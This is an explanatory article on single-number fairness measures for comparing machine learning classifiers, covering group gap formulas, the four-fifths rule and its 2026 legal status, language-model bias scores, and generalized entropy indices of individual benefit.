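# Single-number measures of discrimination for comparing machine learning models, and their limits

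## How two models can be compared on discrimination

Banks, employers and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial. These models learn patterns from records of past cases and use them to predict, for example, whether a new applicant will repay a loan. The resulting decisions can disadvantage some groups more than others, even when nobody intends this. A characteristic that divides people into such groups, like sex, race or age, is called a protected attribute. The law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) treats indirect discrimination as the form that applies to machine learning.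 It adds the precondition that one possible decision must be better for the person than the other, as getting a loan is better than being refused one.

Much of the research on the subject concerns whether a model is fair. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) instead asked which of two unfair models is more unfair. They argued that earlier work could classify a model as fair or unfair but had no principled way to express how unfair it was.

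### Conditions and measures

A model either meets a fairness condition or fails it, while a fairness measure shows how far the model is from meeting it. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines a fairness score as the absolute difference between the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision, and turns it into a fairness criterion by requiring a particular value, such as zero. Suppose one bank lends to 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, while a second lends to 60% and 58%. Both fail the condition of equal rates, but their scores of 0.15 and 0.02 show that the second bank is closer to meeting it.

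Applying a cut-off to a measure turns it back into a condition that a model either meets or fails. Žliobaitė reports that US courts quantify discrimination with the impact ratio, the protected group's rate of positive outcomes divided by the other group's, and deem decisions discriminatory when the ratio is below 80%. The first bank's ratio is 75% and the second's is about 97%, so only the first fails. A third bank with a ratio of 40% would also fail, and the result would not show that its ratio was much lower than the first bank's. Tests of statistical significance have a similar weakness because they also give only a yes or a no. A trivial difference can be significant in a very large sample, and a result may fail to reach significance only because the sample was small.

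### Why a developer needs a number

A model rarely meets every condition. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and others proved that several of the common conditions cannot all hold for an imperfect model when the groups differ in the share of their members who repay or reoffend. But Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that, with a small margin of error, a large set of models can satisfy three of the conflicting conditions together, even when these shares differ moderately. Developers still need to measure how far a model is from the target to tell whether it is within that margin.

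The developer can also choose among alternative models, because training is almost always partly random. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) lists several things that can vary between training runs, including the subset of data, the order in which the algorithm processes it and the choice of input features. Many of the resulting models may be equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that a developer can therefore pick a fairer model with little or no loss of accuracy. A less discriminatory algorithm is an alternative model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity between groups. Choosing one can become a legal duty, because a court may ask whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality. The interview guide in *The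 Fair Lending Model* (2026) includes a question for lenders about how similar two models must be before they are free to prefer the one that behaves more equally.

With two groups and two models, a person can compare the figures by eye. This soon becomes difficult with more groups and models. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, chart the accuracy of three hypothetical spam filters by the writer's age and language, and it is already hard to see which filter has the smallest disparities. A practitioner tuning a neural network may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models to compare.

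A further reason, according to Speicher and colleagues, is that methods for training fairer models often rely on proxies for fairness that are convenient to compute and specific to one type of model. These proxies cannot be used to compare how much accuracy models from different methods lose for the fairness they gain.

### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

A classifier here is a model that sorts people into two classes. Each person has a true label, which records what they did or would do (repaid or defaulted, for example), and a predicted label, which determines the decision. Label 1 always means the favourable outcome, the decision a person wants. A confusion matrix is a table of the four possible combinations of true and predicted labels.

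| | Model predicts 1 (grants) | Model predicts 0 (refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| True label 1 | True positive | False negative |
| True label 0 | False positive | True negative |

A false positive is a person who gets the loan but does not merit it according to the true label, and a false negative is a person who merits it but does not get it. Speicher and colleagues treat the labels in the data as the labels people deserve, an assumption that fails when the records contain past discrimination.

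The rates differ in whom they count:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome.
- The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is 1. It describes the people, whatever the model does.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with true label 0 who receive the favourable outcome.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with true label 1 who do not.
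- The false discovery rate is the share of those selected whose true label is 0.
- The false omission rate is the share of those refused whose true label is 1.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true label.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator, the number of false positives, but different denominators. They are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, defines the false positive rate with the false discovery rate's denominator.

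Studies of reoffending often use the opposite code, which swaps the names of the errors. Chouldechova gives label 1 to defendants who reoffend, so a false positive in her paper is someone rated high risk who does not reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the same code for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.85%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.45%) had a medium or high score. ProPublica lists these as false positive rates. If label 1 is instead the favourable outcome, a low-risk rating, they are false negative rates, because these defendants merited a low rating and did not get it. The false negative rates in the same analysis, 27.99% for Black and 47.72% for white defendants, become false positive rates. A reader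 who misses the switch will think that Black defendants more often got low ratings they did not merit, when in fact white defendants did.

### Ten people and two classifiers

Speicher and colleagues illustrate their question with ten people in three groups and two classifiers, C1 and C2.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | g1 | g1 | g2 | g2 | g2 | g2 | g3 | g3 | g3 | g3 |
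| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 predicts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 predicts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the next table come from counting people within each group. In g2, for example, persons 3, 5 and 6 have true label 0, and C1 selects two of them, so its false positive rate is 2/3. Person 4 is the only one in g2 with true label 1, and C1 refuses that person, so its false negative rate is 1. The "gap" columns give the highest group's figure minus the lowest group's.

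| | C1: g1 | C1: g2 | C1: g3 | C1 gap | C2: g1 | C2: g2 | C2: g3 | C2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| False negative rate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| False discovery rate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| False omission rate | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
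| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C1 meets one condition, equal selection rates, and C2 meets none, so a count of conditions would favour C1. Comparing the gaps between groups gives a less clear result. C1 has smaller gaps in the false omission rate and the selection rate, C2 has smaller gaps in the false negative rate, the false discovery rate and accuracy, and they tie on the false positive rate. C1 makes fewer mistakes overall, four against six, but the members of g2 have reason to prefer C2 because it classifies two of them correctly and C1 only one.

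Even the row on which C1 looks perfect can be disputed. The three groups have base rates of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75, which are also C2's selection rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Eva that a group's average risk score should mirror its base rate. If one treats the yes-or-no predictions as scores, C2 satisfies that proposal and C1 violates it, even though C2 gives most of its favourable outcomes to the wrong people.

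In this example, group g1 has only one person with each true label, so changing one decision can move an error rate in that group from 0 to 1.

### Three choices behind every score

Any single discrimination score for classifiers C1 and C2 depends on what we measure, which groups we measure it for, and which formula we use to combine the results. Changing any one of these can reverse their ranking.

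The base metric is the quantity computed separately for each group, and the choice of metric can change which model has the larger gap. C1 has the larger gap in false negative rate, while C2 has the larger gap in false omission rate. Another approach uses a benefit function, which gives each person a non-negative number for how well the decision treated them. Speicher and colleagues compute an index from such benefits. C1 scores 0.2 and C2 scores 0.3, so C2 is more unfair by this index. Wilms and Heitz explain that the value of a decision may depend on the true label. For example, a medical treatment helps a patient who has the disease, but its side effects may harm one who does not, so equal selection rates could hide very unequal consequences. Their scheme, taken from earlier work by Baumann and colleagues, gives a value to each of the four combinations of decision and true label. The selection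 rate is the special case in which everyone selected counts as 1 and everyone refused counts as 0.

The choice of groups can matter just as much. If g1 and g2 are merged and compared with g3, C1 refuses one of the two people with true label 1 in the merged group and one of three in g3, so its gap in false negative rates falls from 1.00 to 0.17. C2 refuses both in the merged group, and its gap stays at 0.67. C1 now has a smaller gap than C2 instead of a larger one, though no decision has changed. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, add that one must also choose which comparisons to make: every pair of groups, each group against everyone outside it, or each group against the whole population. Groups can be as small as a single person.

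The last choice is the summary measure, the formula that turns the groups' base metrics into one number. Lum and colleagues call it a meta-metric and treat it as a model's distance from an ideal in which no group gets worse performance than another. They collect formulas in use, including the difference between the highest and lowest group, the ratio of the two, and the average distance from the mean. C1 is worse than C2 on the difference in accuracy (0.75 against 0.50) but better on the ratio, which is 4 for C1 and has no finite value for C2 because C2's accuracy in g1 is zero. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos split the choice of formula into two steps, comparing two groups and reducing many comparisons to one value. For the second step, Žliobaitė recommends the largest disparity, after conversations with legal experts, and mentions a sum weighted by group size as the alternative. Papers seldom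 argue for or against counting group size, an omission for which Speicher and colleagues criticize many earlier papers.

Scores from different formulas do not share a scale. In *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, Mendez and Kampik (2026) apply two inequality indices from economics to six households that receive 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 units. The Gini index is 0.5 and the Theil index is 0.43, and they conclude that the distribution is somewhat fairer on the Theil index. That conclusion is doubtful because, for six households, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.83, while the Theil index can reach about 1.79. Scores can be used to rank two models only if they were calculated with the same formula, groups and base metric.

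### Four views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about which choices are right because they disagree about what discrimination is. In the oldest view in this literature, discrimination is one group's disadvantage relative to another, and the score should be the gap between them. Speicher and colleagues would measure inequality in how a model's decisions benefit all individuals, and count inequality between groups as one part of it. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) argue that equality is not enough, since a model can treat everyone equally badly. They would score how well off people are under each model, with extra weight on those who get least. Others would report several measures side by side, with no overall score, and let people who know the case decide which disparities matter.

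## First view: measure the gap between groups

The oldest measures of discrimination compare outcomes for different groups, and anti-discrimination law gives the strongest reason for doing so. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. American lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact, which roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination in European law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts the case in *Constitutionality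 of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written to narrow the doctrine.

A disparate-impact claim starts with a comparison between groups, and a gap measure turns that comparison into a number. Its sign can show which group is worse off. People without statistical training can understand a result such as "women got the loan 15 percentage points less often than men". To compute a gap in selection rates, an auditor needs only each person's group and the decision. The auditor doesn't have to determine who deserved a loan or how much a loan benefits a borrower who will default.

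Lum and colleagues defend the focus on groups because they think disparities between demographic groups matter in themselves. In their view, measures of inequality between individuals address a different problem. For example, a fair lottery for scarce places leaves winners and losers very unequal but puts no group at a disadvantage, so its gap is close to zero. Supporters of the third view object that a model that refuses everybody also has a gap of zero.

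### Six formulas for two groups

In this example, two models each judge 100 members of a protected group and 100 members of the rest of the population, which Žliobaitė calls the general group. Model A picks 2 people from the protected group and 4 from the general group, while Model B picks 60 and 75. In the formulas below, p is the protected group's selection rate, g is the general group's, and t is the rate for both groups combined.

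- The mean difference is g − p. Calders and Verwer called it the discrimination score in 2010, and Žliobaitė found that it was the most popular measure in early research on the subject.
- The impact ratio is p / g.
- The elift ratio is p / t, which compares the protected group with everyone instead of with the general group.
- The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. A group's odds are the number of people selected for each person refused, so the ratio is p / (1 − p) divided by g / (1 − g).
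- Normalized mutual information measures how much a person's group reveals about the decision. It takes the information that group and decision share, in bits, and divides it by the square root of the product of their two entropies. Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it.
- The normalized difference, Žliobaitė's own proposal, is (g − p) / d_max, where d_max is the largest difference that could arise if the model selected the same number of people.

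d_max is the difference between the groups when the number of favourable outcomes is fixed and the general group receives them first. If they run out before everyone in that group has one, the protected group gets none, and the difference equals t divided by the general group's share of the population. If some are left over, every refusal falls on the protected group, and the difference equals the overall refusal rate, 1 − t, divided by the protected group's share. The smaller of the two figures is d_max.

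Model A selects 6 people out of 200. If all six were from the general group, the selection rates would be 6% and 0%, so d_max is 0.06. The actual difference of 0.02 is a third of d_max. Model B selects 135 people. If 100 were from the general group and 35 from the protected group, the rates would be 100% and 35%, so d_max is 0.65. The actual difference of 0.15 is 23% of d_max.

| Measure | Value when rates are equal | Model A | Model B | Less unequal model |
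|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | A |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| Elift ratio | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | B |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | B, barely |
| Normalized mutual information | 0 | 0.006 | 0.020 | A |
| Normalized difference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.23 | B |

Published odds ratios are directly comparable only when they have the same group's odds in the numerator. The formula in Žliobaitė's survey puts the general group's odds there, so model A's ratio would be 2.04 instead of 0.49.

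Most of these formulas also work with other base metrics, such as the false negative rate. Žliobaitė warns about balanced residuals, an error-based measure that compares how far, on average, each group's predictions fall short of the recorded outcomes. If the records contain past discrimination and a model reproduces them perfectly, every error is zero and the measure detects no discrimination. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can still look discriminatory by this measure.

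When a model gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the general group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the protected group. A value of 0.5 means no gap. For yes-or-no decisions, with ties counted as half, the area equals 0.5 plus half the mean difference, so the two measures rank models the same way.

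### What each formula holds fixed

The mean difference gives every percentage point the same weight, whatever the overall selection rate. In effect, it counts how many more members of the protected group a model would have to select to match the general group's rate, which is two for model A and fifteen for model B. Someone who cares about how many people lose out has good reason to use it.

The impact ratio compares the groups' relative chances of being accepted. A member of the protected group is half as likely as a member of the general group to be accepted by model A, and 80% as likely to be accepted by model B, so B looks better. Counting refusals instead reverses the ranking. Model A refuses 98% of the protected group and 96% of the general group, a ratio of 1.02, while model B refuses 40% and 25%, a ratio of 1.6. The mean difference has the same size whichever outcome is counted. The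 odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, so it ranks the models the same way in both cases, and it puts them almost level.

The normalized difference compares the difference in rates between groups with the difference under the worst possible allocation, given the same number of favourable outcomes and the same group sizes. This suits an employer with six jobs and 200 applicants, because even hiring nobody from the protected group would not have produced a large difference in rates.

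Žliobaitė compared the formulas on synthetic data. For each setting, she generated 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. She then chose a share of them, say half, and reassigned group membership within that share so that the general group had all the highest scores. That share counted as the true amount of discrimination. She gave the favourable outcome to the people with the highest scores, applied each measure, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

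The normalized difference recovered the true amount of discrimination across the settings. The mean difference was inaccurate when the data were unbalanced. With 90% of people in the protected group and 90% of people selected, it stayed close to zero even when true discrimination was near its maximum, because its largest possible value (d_max) under those conditions is 0.11. When few people were selected, ratios could indicate heavy discrimination where there was almost none. Žliobaitė recommends the normalized difference in general, and the mean difference when groups and outcomes are roughly balanced. She advises against ratios, and against mutual information because it has no sign and understates discrimination in the middle of the range.

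The experiment is weaker evidence for the normalized difference than it looks. The simulation defines full discrimination as ranking the whole general group ahead of the whole protected group. The same ranking defines d_max, so the normalized difference was bound to do well. A simulation that defined true discrimination as a fixed ratio between the groups' chances would have favoured the impact ratio.

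The normalized difference also changes with the make-up of the population. If the protected group made up 90% of applicants and each model kept its selection rate for each group, model A's normalized difference would fall from 0.33 to 0.09 and model B's would rise from 0.23 to 0.35. Their ranking would reverse, although each applicant's chances would be the same. The mean difference and the impact ratio would not change.

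These conflicts disappear in the common case where two models judge the same people and select the same number of them. Any extra place for the general group is then one fewer for the protected group, so a larger difference in favour of the general group always comes with a lower impact ratio, elift ratio and odds ratio, and with a larger normalized difference. All six formulas rank the models the same way as long as both models favour the same group. A developer comparing two versions of a hiring model can often arrange this by choosing cut-off scores that let the same number of applicants through. Comparing models A and B still requires choosing a formula, because one selects 3% of people and the other 67.5%.

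### Gaps that another factor explains

All the formulas so far treat the whole gap as discrimination. Žliobaitė objects that this is right only if everyone is equally qualified, and recommends using the formulas as parts of conditional measures, which first remove the share of the gap that a legitimate factor explains. Kamiran and colleagues proposed one such measure, the unexplained difference, in 2013.

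For example, 100 women and 100 men apply to a university with two programmes. Of the women, 80 choose medicine and 20 choose computer science. Of the men, 40 choose medicine and 60 choose computer science. Medicine admits 20% of applicants of either sex, while computer science admits 60% of men and 50% of women. The university therefore admits 26 women and 44 men, so the mean difference is 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18.

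Most of this difference arises because women more often apply to the programme that is harder to get into. To calculate how much, Kamiran and colleagues first assign each programme a desired acceptance rate. They recommend using the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 0.20 for medicine and 0.55 for computer science. They then multiply each rate by the share of men who chose that programme minus the share of women who did. Medicine contributes 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.80) = −0.08, and computer science contributes 0.55 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.22. These sum to an explained difference of 0.14. The remaining 0.04 is unexplained and comes entirely from the unequal admission rates in computer science.

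The desired rate is a judgement about how the university should have behaved. The unexplained difference is 0.02 if the university should have admitted both men and women to computer science at the men's rate of 60%, and 0.06 if it should have used the women's rate of 50%.

It is harder to decide which factors may count as explanations. Banks used to refuse loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods with a high share of non-white residents, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who accepted neighbourhood as a legitimate factor would explain away most of the racial gap, even though the neighbourhood rule caused it. Mancuhan and Clifton's belift ratio (2014) goes to the other extreme. As Žliobaitė points out, no factor correlated with the protected attribute counts as an explanation under this measure, so in the university example the different admission rates of the two programmes would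 themselves count as discriminatory.

When there are several factors, analysts need to decide which people are comparable. Kamiran and colleagues group similar applicants into clusters and treat each cluster as they would a programme. Calders and colleagues use a person's other characteristics to estimate how likely that person is to belong to the protected group, then sort people into five bands by this estimate and measure the gap within each band. Žliobaitė concedes that the results may vary with such internal choices. A conditional measure is often closer than a raw gap to what people mean by discrimination, but it loses much of the simplicity that makes raw gaps appealing.

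### More than two groups

With more than two groups, a single-number measure must combine several gaps. Lum and colleagues list the summary measures in use. Two models that each judge four groups show how these measures differ. Model P selects 70% of each of three groups and 50% of the fourth, for an average of 65%. Model Q selects 49% of each of two groups and 31% of each of the other two, for an average of 40%.

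| Summary measure | How to compute it | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Largest rate minus smallest | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Max-min ratio | Largest rate divided by smallest | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| Maximum absolute difference | Largest distance of any group from the mean rate | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the mean rate | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of groups minus one | 0.010 | 0.011 |

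Model Q is better on the max-min difference and the maximum absolute difference, and model P is better on the other three. The max-min measures use only the two extreme groups, so any other group's rate could move between those extremes without changing the result. The mean absolute deviation and the variance use every group, and they are higher for Q because two of its four groups are far behind, while P has only one. The variance squares the distances, so it gives extra weight to a group that is far from the rest.

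None of the five measures has a sign, so a max-min difference of 0.20 doesn't show which group is behind and should be reported with the names of the two groups. The formulas also give a group of 50 people the same weight as a group of 50,000, though some researchers multiply the maximum absolute difference by group size. Microsoft's Fairlearn software summarizes gaps by their extremes. Lum and colleagues had not found anyone using the variance, but they added it partly because they could calculate how much it exaggerates gaps when groups are small. All these summaries exaggerate gaps in that case. Another measure on their list, the generalized entropy index, is the basis of the second view.

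### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for a gap is the American four-fifths rule. According to Wikipedia's *Disparate impact*, a panel of 32 professionals drew it up for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971, and the state published it in guidelines in 1972. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

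The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. Enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is therefore a guide for agencies, and weaker than the courtroom test that Žliobaitė describes. Model B's ratio is exactly four-fifths, so it is not below the threshold. Model A's ratio is far below it, although its two selection rates are only two percentage points apart.

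A ratio below the four-fifths line does not settle a case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. This last step is the legal basis for asking employers about less discriminatory algorithms. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) advised employers on applying these requirements to selection tools that use AI. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that many efforts by computer scientists to make models fair cite the rule as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. A ratio alone cannot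 measure compliance, because it bears only on the first step.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results, including the ratios. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected category, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category scoring above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and lawfully keep using the tool, although the result could help someone bringing a claim under other laws.

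### Where US disparate-impact law stood in late 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that liability for unequal outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping them.

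The office would treat a disparity only as a way to uncover likely intent. On its reading, common requirements such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. Claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well with less disparate impact. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer's judgement prevails.

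Former agency leaders have rejected this reading, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and they criticized the office for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. Their argument from precedent is strong under current law, since Congress wrote the three-step test into Title VII in 1991 and an executive opinion cannot repeal it. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, because an employer judged by a ratio can improve it by adjusting decisions according to race, which the law also forbids.

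Federal agencies have meanwhile been withdrawing from this kind of enforcement:

- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. OPM kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates the change to July 31.
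- The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The commission appears not to have published a final rule by early December.

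The EEOC's rescission would not bind the other agencies that adopted the guidelines in 1978, and it would not end private lawsuits. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers that disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines. Even on the Justice Department's narrow reading, a claimant has to show that an alternative would have less disparate impact. Title VII prescribes no formula for "less", so a claimant and an employer could each calculate correctly and still disagree about which of two models has less disparate impact.

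### Gap scores for language models

Developers also apply gap scores to language models, which often make no decision about anyone. *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2022), a widely used test, consists of multiple-choice questions about two people from different social groups, with "unknown" as a third answer. In the ambiguous questions the passage does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The bias score is twice the share of answers other than "unknown" that fit a stereotype, minus 1. For ambiguous questions, this result is multiplied by the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 8 of the other 10, its score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect 0 on these questions but fails every question whose passage does contain the answer, so developers need to report accuracy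 on those questions beside the bias score. Another method compares a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the person's group. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) varied the age, sex and race of the person in 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured the change in the log-odds of a "yes". This change is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Here too, a model that gives every applicant the same answer shows no gap, however poor its decisions are.

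## Second view: measure how unequally a model benefits individuals

As supporters of the first view point out, a fair lottery puts no group at a disadvantage. But if a bank uses a lottery to choose which 100 of 200 applicants get loans, and half of the applicants would repay, about 50 people who would have repaid get no loan and about 50 who will default get one.

Supporters of the second view think that a good borrower refused a loan by lottery has been treated unfairly, whatever their group. Speicher and colleagues therefore compare the benefits that individuals get from a model's decisions, using indices that economists developed to measure income inequality.

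This approach avoids one weakness of gap measures, because an index computed over individuals stays the same however an analyst draws the groups. With gap measures, merging groups g1 and g2 changed which of the classifiers C1 and C2 had the larger gap. The analyst also has to state how much each kind of decision is worth to a person.

### From decisions to benefits

Speicher and colleagues calculate each person's benefit, b, as follows:

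b = predicted label − true label + 1

A false positive has a benefit of 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and a false negative has a benefit of 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. Everyone the model classifies correctly has a benefit of 1. Adding 1 keeps the benefits from being negative, because many inequality indices cannot handle negative numbers.

This function compares what people get with what they deserve. An applicant whom the bank rightly refuses has the same benefit as one whom it rightly accepts, although only the second gets a loan. Equal benefits therefore mean that the model has favoured or wronged everyone to the same degree, not that everyone is equally well off.

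Speicher and colleagues accept that other definitions of benefit may suit other purposes. For example, a defendant would always prefer a low-risk rating, while the public would prefer a correct one. *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (Jin, Gim and colleagues, 2023) lets the analyst choose both the benefit of a correct decision and the amount that an error adds or subtracts. These choices can change which model looks worse.

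If benefits are defined differently, the same method can also reproduce the usual group conditions. A dash in the table means the calculation leaves those people out.

| Condition | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal false negative rates | 1 | – | – | 0 |
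| Equal false discovery rates | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Equal false omission rates | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Equal treatment of individuals relative to desert | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the benefits in the top row, a group's mean benefit is its selection rate, so a model meets the condition of equal selection rates if all groups have the same mean benefit. The other group conditions work the same way. The benefit assigned to a false positive varies from 0 to 2, depending on whether the analyst treats it as a mistake or as good luck for the person.

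### Six axioms

Economists judge inequality indices by axioms, conditions they think a reasonable index should satisfy. Speicher and colleagues argue that the same conditions suit a measure of unfairness. In the examples below, (0, 1, 2) stands for three people who receive benefits of 0, 1 and 2.

- Anonymity: the index depends on the benefits and not on who has them. If Ann, Ben and Cara go from (0, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 1), the index stays the same.
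- Population invariance: copying the whole population leaves the index unchanged, so (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2) have the same score. An analyst can then compare populations of different sizes.
- Transfer principle: moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off person lowers the index, as long as the two don't swap ranks. Going from (0, 1, 2) to (0.5, 1, 1.5) must lower it.
- Zero-normalization: the index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. Both (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) score zero.
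- Scale invariance: multiplying every benefit by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged, so (0, 1, 2) and (0, 10, 20) have the same score.
- Subgroup decomposability: for any division of the population into groups, the index is the sum of a between-group component and a within-group component. If one group has (0, 2) and the other (1, 1), both have a mean of 1, so all the inequality is within groups. If they have (1, 1) and (2, 2), all of it is between groups.

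These axioms are familiar from the study of incomes, but some have surprising effects when the benefits come from decisions. Anonymity, for example, means that a model that wrongly refuses ten people gets the same overall score whether all ten are Black or only one is. The difference can show up only when the score is split into its components.

When a developer corrects one false negative and one false positive together, the two individuals' benefits change from (0, 2) to (1, 1). The transfer principle covers this case, so the index must fall. Correcting only one of the errors changes the total benefit, so the principle does not apply and the index can rise.

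Under scale invariance, a given difference counts for less among people with high benefits. The benefits (0, 1) and (1, 2) both differ by 1, but in (1, 2) one person has twice as much as the other, while in (0, 1) one person has all the benefit. Any scale-invariant inequality index that also satisfies the transfer principle is lower for (1, 2).

Anonymity also separates this approach from an earlier definition of individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues (2012) required a model to treat similar people similarly, which means comparing features such as age or previous arrests. Speicher and colleagues object that a court could meet this requirement by releasing every defendant, regardless of what each deserved, or by reversing every decision of a fair model, since similar people would still be treated alike. Their own index handles reversal well, because the reversed version of a perfect model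 gives a benefit of 2 to everyone undeserving and 0 to everyone deserving. However, a court that releases everyone can still get a very low inequality score.

### The generalized entropy index

Speicher and colleagues use the generalized entropy index. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and mean benefit μ, the formula is

GE(α) = 1 / [n α (α − 1)] × Σ [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1]

The symbol Σ means adding up the bracketed term for all n people. Each person's benefit is divided by the mean, which makes the index scale-invariant. The analyst chooses the parameter α (alpha), and a higher value makes the index more sensitive to differences among people with high benefits, while a lower value makes it more sensitive to differences among those with low benefits. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) adopts the index but gives the denominator as α(1 − α), which produces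 negative scores.

The general formula would divide by zero if α were 0 or 1, so these values have formulas of their own.

| α | Formula | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average of ln(μ / b) | Mean log deviation |
| 1 | Average of (b / μ) × ln(b / μ) | Theil index |
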